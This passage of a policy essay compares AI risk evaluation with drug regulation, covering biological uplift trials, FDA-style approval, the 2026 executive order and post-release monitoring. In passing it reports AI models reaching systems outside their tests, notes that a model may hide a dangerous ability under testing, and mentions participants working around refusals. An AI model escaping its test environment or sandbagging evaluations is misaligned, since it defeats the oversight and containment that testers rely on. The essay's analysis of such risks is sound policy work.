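The result is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. If model access tripled the completion rate, the trial would have had about a 70% chance of producing a significant result, and the 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result should therefore make people more doubtful that the models of 2025 could turn novices into competent virologists, but it gives little reason to doubt that they could make success twice as likely.

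In a drug trial, an inconclusive result counts against the company, because it has to show that its drug works. If an AI developer treats an inconclusive uplift trial as reassurance, the developer has the opposite incentive, because a smaller trial is easier to pass.

Medicine handles this problem in drug-safety trials by setting a limit on the increase in harm that the results must rule out. In 2008 the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart attacks and strokes. The upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval and eventually below 1.3. The laboratory trial, with an upper end of 2.62, would have failed. If models made no difference and 6.6% of people finished either way, a trial would need about 640 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit.

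This remedy would transfer well, though someone would have to decide how much uplift is tolerable. The usual standards for scientific claims could make uplift harder to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine and other fields, and recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. That threshold reduces false alarms, but it would have cut the laboratory trial's chance of detecting a doubling to less than one in ten. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with intervals, which would be more useful here.

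*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, rejects formal significance tests for uplift studies. It argues that regulators don't currently use these studies for go/no-go decisions, so researchers should focus on describing how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are valuable, and the 22 intermediate steps were more informative than nine completions. But developers do use uplift trials to choose safeguards, so they need to know how large an effect a trial could have missed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, asks for this information.

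### Two earlier trials

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts who didn't know which group each answer came from scored it out of ten. Average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

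That conclusion depended on a correction for running many tests. Someone who runs 50 tests at the usual 5% level should expect two or three significant results by luck, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, so correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

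Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called the correction unnecessary because the trial was meant to test whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He has a good case, although it would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its endpoint beforehand. When no endpoint is set in advance, critics and companies can both choose the measure that best supports their position afterwards.

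Two of his other arguments are weaker. He compares the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so one unusually good group could have produced all five results. He also notes that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 did very well on one task, compared with one of 25 without it, but a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would appear by luck about 17% of the time.

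OpenAI itself warned against relying on significance here, because missing a real danger may cost much more than raising a false alarm.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial for Claude Opus 4 with much smaller groups. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

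With nine people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if that difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. For a difference that large, the average person with Claude would have to outscore nearly nine in ten of the people without it.

Anthropic's chief scientist told TIME that people with Opus 4 did significantly better than people with Google or earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic had set a fivefold improvement as its sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that because the internet group averaged 25%, people with Claude would have needed to score 125% to meet that threshold. That is impossible if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range of scores or the grading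 rubric.

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified. Anthropic also put the burden of proof where a drug regulator would, by treating its uncertainty as a reason for caution.

### What about newer models?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the participants' conversations from 2025. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, so the novices' clumsiness wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which makes a larger effect plausible today, but it would take another trial to find out whether novices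 can use that advice.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study that used an unreleased model and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable "red teams" of non-experts, which they divided among three groups in each of the four fields. An even split would put only about 44 in each group, fewer than in the laboratory trial. Smaller groups can be enough when a study measures gradual scores instead of counting rare successes, but the total of 527 still makes the study look stronger than it is.

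### When the user's skill is part of the treatment

Unlike a pill, which works in much the same way for everyone who takes it, a model is more or less useful depending on what people ask it. In the laboratory trial, participants' use over eight weeks ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavy users weren't significantly more successful than light users. This doesn't show that heavier use is useless, because participants weren't randomly assigned to heavy or light use, and those who were stuck may have asked the most questions.

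*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports stronger evidence that users limited performance. On computer-based biology problems, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but the models alone often did better than novices using them.

Surgical trials have the same difficulty, since a new operation may look bad only because the surgeons haven't mastered it. Some trials therefore admit only surgeons with a good record or a minimum number of past operations. Others randomly assign patients to surgeons who each perform the operation they know best. AI researchers could similarly train participants until they pass a test of using the model, or add a group of experienced users. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of general training before random assignment, and acknowledge that more proficient users might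 have achieved more.

The controlled trial is one of the more useful methods to borrow from medicine, but a safety decision needs results from both beginners and practised users. Trials with beginners show how many people could be dangerous now, and trials with practised users show what a patient attacker might learn to do in a few months.

### Keeping people in the dark

Patients on a placebo usually can't tell that they aren't getting the drug, but people without an AI model know they don't have one, and may give up sooner. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may also use commercial AI tools after hours, or come across AI-written text through an ordinary search engine. Patients have broken trial rules too, and in early trials of AIDS drugs some shared their pills so that everyone would get at least a partial dose.

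In the laboratory trial, the two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the internet group doesn't seem to have become discouraged. Only four of its members admitted to occasionally using AI for help, and excluding them didn't change any conclusions.

Surgeons can sometimes hide who received the real treatment by performing sham operations. In a 2002 trial of keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, some patients got only the cuts in the skin, and they did as well as those who had the real procedure. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give the comparison group an older model with an identical interface. That would hide which model is new, but it would measure only the newer model's improvement over the older one. Measuring the total effect would still require a group with only internet access.

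When participants know which group they are in, researchers can at least hide this from the graders. This works better with laboratory samples than with essays. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 tended to write longer, more detailed answers, which may have raised their scores for completeness even if they hadn't found out any more than the others. An alert grader might also have guessed who had used the model.

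*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small trial in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. As another precaution, the researchers recorded everything the participants typed and published the logs so that others could look for signs of bias.

### A stand-in for the real harm

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every uplift trial measures a substitute. Doctors often use a substitute too, called a surrogate endpoint, when the outcome they care about is rare or takes years. For example, they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

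A surrogate can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a later trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

Doctors trust blood pressure as a guide to stroke risk because many trials have measured both, and drugs that lower blood pressure usually reduce strokes. Nobody can check an uplift trial this way, because no trial counts biological attacks. Researchers must rely on judgement instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Forecasters had expected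 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks in the 2025 trial, so their estimates of something even harder to predict deserve some caution.

Ho and Berg note that a trial may overstate the danger if it supplies a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to get, and may understate it if the trial is much shorter than a real attempt or its participants are less determined than a real attacker. The 2025 trial had both problems, since it supplied the laboratory and lasted eight weeks.

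Researchers can still check cheap surrogates against expensive ones. Zhang's on-screen tasks showed a 4.16-fold gain (interval 2.63 to 6.87), while the pooled laboratory estimate was about 1.4, with an upper bound of 2.62. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and measures, but it suggests that on-screen results may exaggerate what novices can do in a laboratory. If researchers gave the same people both kinds of task with each new generation of models, they could measure how well on-screen results predict laboratory results.

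### Results that arrive too late

Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended, which is fast by medical standards, but by then the developers had newer models. The treatment also changed during the trial, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out and the model group got access to both.

The guidelines for AI trials recommend fixing the model version at the start. This makes the result easier to interpret, but few people may still be using that version by the time the trial ends.

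During the COVID-19 pandemic, British researchers dealt with a similar problem by running one permanent trial, called RECOVERY, instead of separate trials. They added new treatments as these became available and dropped those that had clearly succeeded or failed, while keeping the same hospitals and procedures. They had their first major result, that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives, within about three months.

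A permanent uplift trial could add each important model in the same way, and keep recruiting people to the internet group so that the comparison stays current. This would save the months that researchers now spend on design and recruitment, but participants would still need eight weeks in the laboratory. Novices willing to spend 39 afternoons in a laboratory are also harder to find than patients were for RECOVERY, which had thousands already in hospital.

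### The average novice and the rare expert

A trial estimates the average effect on its participants. That average helps a doctor choose a treatment for the next patient, but the danger from a model may come from very few people. Marcus made this point about OpenAI's trial, arguing that one malicious expert who creates a deadly pathogen would be enough for a catastrophe.

Suppose a model does nothing for 99% of people but raises the chance of success from zero to 50% for the remaining 1%. The average success rate rises by only half a percentage point. A group of 77 people would have a 46% chance of containing nobody from that 1%, and even if it contained one or two, any success they had would look like luck.

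Medical researchers use subgroup analysis to look for people who respond differently to a treatment, but they have learned to distrust it. In a 1988 trial with over 17,000 heart attack patients, aspirin clearly saved lives. To illustrate the problem with subgroups, the researchers also divided the patients by star sign and found that aspirin appeared to do slightly more harm than good for those born under Gemini or Libra. When researchers test enough subgroups, some will differ by chance, and real differences are easy to miss because each subgroup is small. Hong and colleagues found no type of participant whom the models helped significantly more, but only one task had enough successes for them to check.

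A better method is to run a separate trial with the people of most interest, as drug companies do when they enrol only patients with a certain gene. OpenAI came close by recruiting 50 experts, whose scores rose more than the students'. But the experts also had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students spent some of their time trying to get around refusals. The experts' larger gain may have come from their knowledge or from the version of the model they used.

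Even a good trial with experts would study volunteers who had passed background checks and took part for only a few hours or weeks. For the rarest harms of drugs, doctors don't wait for a difference between averages. A few cases of liver failure with no other explanation can be enough to stop a trial. Testers could likewise ask a handful of specialists to get as far as they safely can with a model, and investigate each success individually. They would learn little about how many people the model helps, but it would be a serious warning if even one specialist used it to solve a problem she had failed to solve without it.

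## Does drug-style approval before release fit AI models?

Even with good uplift trials and reliable hacking tests, somebody would have to decide whether a company may release its model. A regulator decides whether a drug may be sold, and people who call for an "FDA for AI" usually want a regulator with the same power to refuse. That power works for drugs because of facts about drugs, their makers and their risks that may not hold for AI.

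### What a veto adds to a test

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) emphasise in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation combines the power to require tests with the power to block a product because of the results. Many rules grant only one of these powers. For example, a law may make developers report their test results without letting anyone block a release.

Drug companies must get approval before release, and the regulator often wants more evidence than they would be satisfied with, so they run more trials than they would otherwise choose to. They also have a reason to behave well, because they make much of their money from new drugs and will need the same regulator's approval for the next one. AI developers release new models every few months, so the same incentive should work on them.

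*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, emphasises that approval also produces knowledge that might otherwise go unfunded. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, observes that much of the drug industry was opaque until companies had to produce evidence to enter the market.

### Six conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval workable for drugs. The table compares them with the situation of AI in 2026.

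| Condition | Drugs | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The regulator approves a particular molecule | One name can cover several checkpoints, and customers can alter them |
| Identifiable firms | A named sponsor applies for approval | A few companies build the most capable models, but many others modify them |
| Tests that measure known risks | Researchers know most of the likely harms and can estimate how often they occur | Tests can demonstrate some abilities, but nobody has a full list of harms or their probabilities |
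| Visible testing | Companies register trials, which take place in hospitals | Developers largely decide who tests a model, for how long and with what access |
| Visible development | It is hard to sell a new medicine in secret | Large training runs need conspicuous data centres, but fine-tuning doesn't |
| A supporting industry and institutions | The number of firms is manageable, and doctors and insurers control use | There are few leading firms, but no profession controls use |

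The first condition lets regulators pool reports from thousands of patients, because they all took the same molecule. If a hospital reported that Mythos Preview had damaged its network, investigators would need to know which checkpoint and scaffold the hospital was using. A law could define every new set of weights as a new product, but that would miss scaffolds that make old weights more capable. If the law also covered scaffolds, a hobbyist might need approval for a small project.

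Drugs that fail in trials do little harm afterwards, because they aren't sold and few people want to steal them. But an unreleased AI model is as useful to a thief as a released one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring developers to get approval for a large training run, well before release.

The third condition seems the hardest to meet. Drug researchers know that many medicines strain the liver, so they measure liver damage in every trial and have good statistics on what it leads to. With AI, people may be able to name a possible disaster but not estimate its probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when none of their stress tests included a severe enough fall in house prices.

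Visible testing would be easier to arrange, because a government could require it. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and a law could give that decision to a regulator. But the regulator would need a lot of staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and examiners see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter.

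Development of the largest models is probably visible enough for drug-style approval, because data centre owners would notice the amount of computing power that training takes. But a developer could move to a country with weaker rules, and its model could still cause harm everywhere, whereas a dangerous drug mostly harms people in the places where it is sold.

Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of well-established signs of catastrophic risk. But they warn that nothing in their comparison "should be construed as an impossibility result". Several of the conditions exist for drugs partly because the law created them. For instance, the FDA can see trials because companies must register an experimental drug before testing it on people.

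The American system also took more than half a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but did not let it block new drugs from going on sale. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibiotic in a poisonous liquid and sold the mixture without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to show that drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it required evidence that they worked.

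This history suggests that AI regulators could also begin with weaker rules and learn from experience. But drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that this approach is risky if the first disaster might be hard to recover from.

### Voluntary tests and a sudden shutdown

The United States tried something weaker than approval in 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe the order that President Trump signed on 2 June:

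1. Government agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government, before the general public.

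Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. This isn't approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because the government can neither require the tests nor block a release if the results are bad. Levi and colleagues point out that companies may still feel pressure to take part, since staying out could put them at a disadvantage for government contracts.

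Outsiders can't check the classified tests for mistakes, just as they can't check other private tests. Thirty days is longer than outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but short by medical standards. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after it accepts the application. At the AI Security Institute's estimated rate, the hacking ability of the best AI models would grow more than fourfold in that time. A review that long might approve a model just as its developer was ready to replace it.

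The government soon showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. When Anthropic decided to widen access to Claude Fable 5 and its Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't enforce the ban in practice and shut the models down for everyone. Fable came back some weeks later with new restrictions and now routes more requests to weaker models.

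This account comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which sees the episode as evidence of "a licensing system in disguise". Cato says that another private organisation had claimed users could get around Fable's safeguards, and that the government acted on verbal evidence without publishing any expert evaluation. Anthropic claimed officials had tested the model beforehand and assured the company it was safe. The controls ended after private negotiations.

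Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI because it expects politicians to punish companies they dislike and large companies to gain influence over the regulator. But it thinks the present arrangement may be worse. The FDA has to make technical decisions about specific risks through an established procedure, while Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

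Cato's article is an opinion piece, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't publish without helping attackers. That would justify keeping the details of a jailbreak secret, but not the standard. The FDA publishes the reasons for its approvals even though it handles a great deal of confidential company data. The Fable episode is therefore a better argument against improvised vetoes than against approval regulation, which bases vetoes on tests that are public in advance.

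### Where should the gate be?

People who favour stricter rules disagree about what a regulator should approve. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build products on, so a regulator could require approval for the model, for each product, or for both.

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommends both approval before release and oversight afterward. The institute interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA regulates its highest-risk class of medical devices. Under its proposal, developers would have to notify regulators before large training runs and get approval, with outside audits, before putting a foundation model on the market. In high-risk areas such as medicine, a product that uses the model might then need a second approval. After release, companies would have to report incidents, including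 near misses, and restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

The institute also lists weaknesses in its own proposal. The cost of compliance could protect large companies from smaller competitors, and the regulator would depend on the industry for expertise. The FDA's methods mostly assess devices in narrow settings, so they may miss unexpected abilities and economy-wide harms.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods fit best at the second of these gates, where a product has a stated use. For example, a hospital can test whether a program that summarises patients' notes leaves out their allergies. For foundation models, AI Now sees "potentially intractable challenges", because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It suggests looking instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. AI Now takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but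 it considers approval before sale the most powerful point at which to intervene, because companies have the most reason to cooperate while they await permission.

AI Now's argument is convincing for products that might malfunction, but it doesn't cover deliberate misuse. A thief who wants to break into a hospital's network can use the general-purpose model directly instead of the note-summarising program, so requiring approval for medical products wouldn't stop him. Only requiring approval for the model itself could keep it from reaching him, but tests are least able to establish safety at that level.

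A narrower approval requirement at the model level might still work. The regulator could require tests for a few specified dangers, such as attacks on company networks, and demand strong safeguards if a model succeeded at them. The FDA similarly assesses a drug's abuse potential separately from its benefits. The tests would not cover other harms, and a model that did not succeed at the attacks might still be dangerous. But the regulator could act on positive results, which are much more reliable than negative ones.

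### The FDA doubts its own methods

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency already regulates medical software and wants advice on devices built on models like GPT and Claude. It stressed that the paper isn't draft guidance and doesn't propose a policy change.

According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA says its existing methods, developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs," may not be appropriate for generative AI. Those methods rely on testing a representative sample of inputs, which may be impractical because there may be too many possible inputs. Kayla Cristales, an attorney, called this an "open acknowledgement that this is a totally different beast" in comments to MedTech Dive.

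The FDA is considering an approach inspired by the training of doctors. Doctors take exams, train under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but they aren't tested on every patient they might meet. The agency's equivalent for software, which it calls a competency assessment, has two parts.

The first is benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs many tests without patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten things the tests might examine. One is whether the device recognises emergencies without sending everybody to hospital. Another is whether it stays within its intended use when someone tries to manipulate it. Testers would also repeat and reword questions to see whether the answers stayed the same.

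The second part is clinical confirmation, which checks whether good benchmark results carry over to medical practice. The FDA lists five methods, roughly in order of rigour:

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device works on data from past patients |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs alongside real care, but its answers don't affect treatment |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients |
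| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's answers on real cases |
| Prospective study | The manufacturer follows real patients under a plan set in advance, sometimes in a randomised trial |

A low-risk device might need only the earlier methods. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would be low risk, while advice on changing an insulin dose would be high risk.

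The manufacturer would test the finished product rather than the foundation model inside it, which fits AI Now's view of where FDA methods work. In one example, reported by Innolitics, the FDA cleared a product called UpDoc in December 2025. A language model handles UpDoc's conversation, but a fixed protocol governs the medical part. The maker had limited what the general-purpose model could do before anyone had to assess it.

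### Do exams suit software?

Medical exams are informative partly because people's abilities tend to be related. A doctor who can calculate the right dose for a child with kidney failure can almost certainly do it for a healthy adult. Models are less predictable, as the experiment with 20 formats for the same request showed. The FDA's repeated and reworded questions would help, but they can't cover every case. A flaw in a popular device would also affect patients everywhere, whereas an unfit doctor who passes the exams harms only her own patients.

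The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), objects to the idea of general competency altogether. It wants manufacturers to test each task a device is meant to perform, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call for help. It also worries that fixed risk categories would encourage companies to design products to fall just below a boundary. The Chamber represents device makers and has an interest in lighter requirements, but testing particular tasks seems sensible because it shows a hospital what the device can and can't do.

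A medical device manufacturer has to set a pass mark before testing, and normally derives it from the device's design requirements. Lenz (2026), an expert on medical device regulation, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA doesn't explain how to write such requirements for a device whose answers vary and which may keep changing. Lenz thinks this question should come before the choice of tests.

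The comparison with doctors fits dangerous abilities even less well. A medical student wants to pass, so a poor result is decent evidence that she lacks the knowledge. A model may refuse to use a dangerous ability or hide it, and its developer may prefer a low score. The second part of the assessment is also hard to copy. Testers can play attackers much as actors play patients, but they can't run a model alongside a real biological attack to see whether its advice would have helped.

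### Less certainty now, more checks later

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a device is in use. That would be a looser standard than Hassett's "proven safe". To monitor a device, manufacturers might rerun the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for signs of declining performance.

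Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of a device and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, who would save money under the exchange, but its argument about changing software is still good. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices, but in her experience has been reluctant to follow through.

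Whether the exchange is reasonable depends on how many serious errors the device makes before clinicians find one. Suppose they review a random 1% of its conversations and recognise every serious error they see. On average, the device will have made 100 serious errors by the time they find the first. If they review 10%, it will have made ten. Rarer errors take longer to accumulate, but these averages stay the same.

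A hundred errors could be acceptable if each led to an unnecessary trip to the doctor, but not if each caused a fatal dose of insulin. If a model might help someone release a virus, even one successful attempt could be too many. A developer therefore can't make up for weak evidence before the model's release by promising to review conversations afterwards, and would have to check requests before the model answered them.

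A drug can also stay on the market for years after later evidence goes against it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company run another trial. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

The FDA is unlikely to settle any of this soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy could take months or years. It points to AI-enabled devices generally, for which the agency published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance years later. The FDA's new discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

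Congress may separately change how the FDA reviews software. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis.

### When testing itself causes harm

Drug trials begin with a few volunteers so that an unexpected reaction harms only a few people. In 2006 six healthy men in London took an experimental antibody called TGN1412. All six became critically ill within hours, but no one else was harmed. Regulators later advised researchers to give a new drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the others.

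Testing on a small group first protects the public only if the product stays within the group that agreed to test it. In 2026, some AI models reached systems outside their tests. The AI Security Institute reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The owners of outside systems haven't agreed to take part in a test. Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the damage either, because a single copy of a model with internet access can contact millions of computers.

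Precautions that make a test safer can also make it less informative. Giving a model better tools and longer runs brings out its full ability, but could also make an escape more harmful. Cutting the model off from the internet is safer, but it may then lack resources that a real attacker would let it use.

Medicine has faced this difficulty with live vaccines, which contain weakened viruses that can spread from one person to another. In 2017, researchers in Belgium tested two new live polio vaccines on 30 volunteers. To keep the virus from getting out, they housed the volunteers for four weeks in a sealed-off village of converted containers, nicknamed Poliopolis. AI testers could run a powerful model on a closed network built for the purpose. They could also start with one closely watched run, as researchers now start with one volunteer.

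Approval before release comes too late to prevent harm during testing, but drug companies also need permission earlier. In the United States, a company must send the FDA its plans and animal data before first giving a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The government access in Trump's order also lasts up to 30 days, but it comes at the end of development, when the company may already have run the model thousands of times. A regulator following the drug precedent would want to see the plans for containing a very capable model before anyone gave it tools.

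### Who counts the harm afterwards?

Drug companies often fail to finish the studies they promise to do after approval. In 2008 the FDA approved a group of new drugs with 85 such commitments attached. Moore and Furberg, whom Carpenter and Ezell quote, found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of them, or 31%, and had submitted eight for the agency to review. AI Now finds that the FDA has much less power over a company once its drug is on sale. Since 2022 the agency has been able to use its power earlier, by requiring some follow-up trials to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

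Providers of hosted AI models (those that run on the provider's own computers) have a large advantage over drug regulators because they can count every request and record which version answered it. Suppose doctors report 200 cases of a rash to a drug regulator. That is one in 100 if 20,000 people took the drug, but one in 10,000 if two million did, and the reports alone don't show which. The FDA now searches insurance claims and medical records to estimate how many people took a drug.

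The provider usually can't count the harm that results from a model's use. It may know that a model wrote 5,000 working exploits last month without knowing how many were used in attacks. Doctors, by contrast, see patients with side effects. A useful monitoring system would therefore combine the provider's records with incident reports from hospitals, banks and other victims, much as drug regulators combine prescription records with diagnoses. But providers are unlikely to hand over embarrassing records voluntarily, and some business customers have agreements that their conversations won't be stored at all.

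A provider can also withdraw a hosted model much faster than a drug company can recover pills that patients already have. Anthropic stopped all access to Fable, though this also cut off people using it for ordinary work. A regulator could therefore grant approval for six months at a time and let it lapse if the provider didn't deliver its reports.

Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can't count how often people use it, see what they ask it or withdraw it. If regulators accept weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards, they should do so only for hosted models, and require developers of downloadable models to produce the stronger evidence before release.
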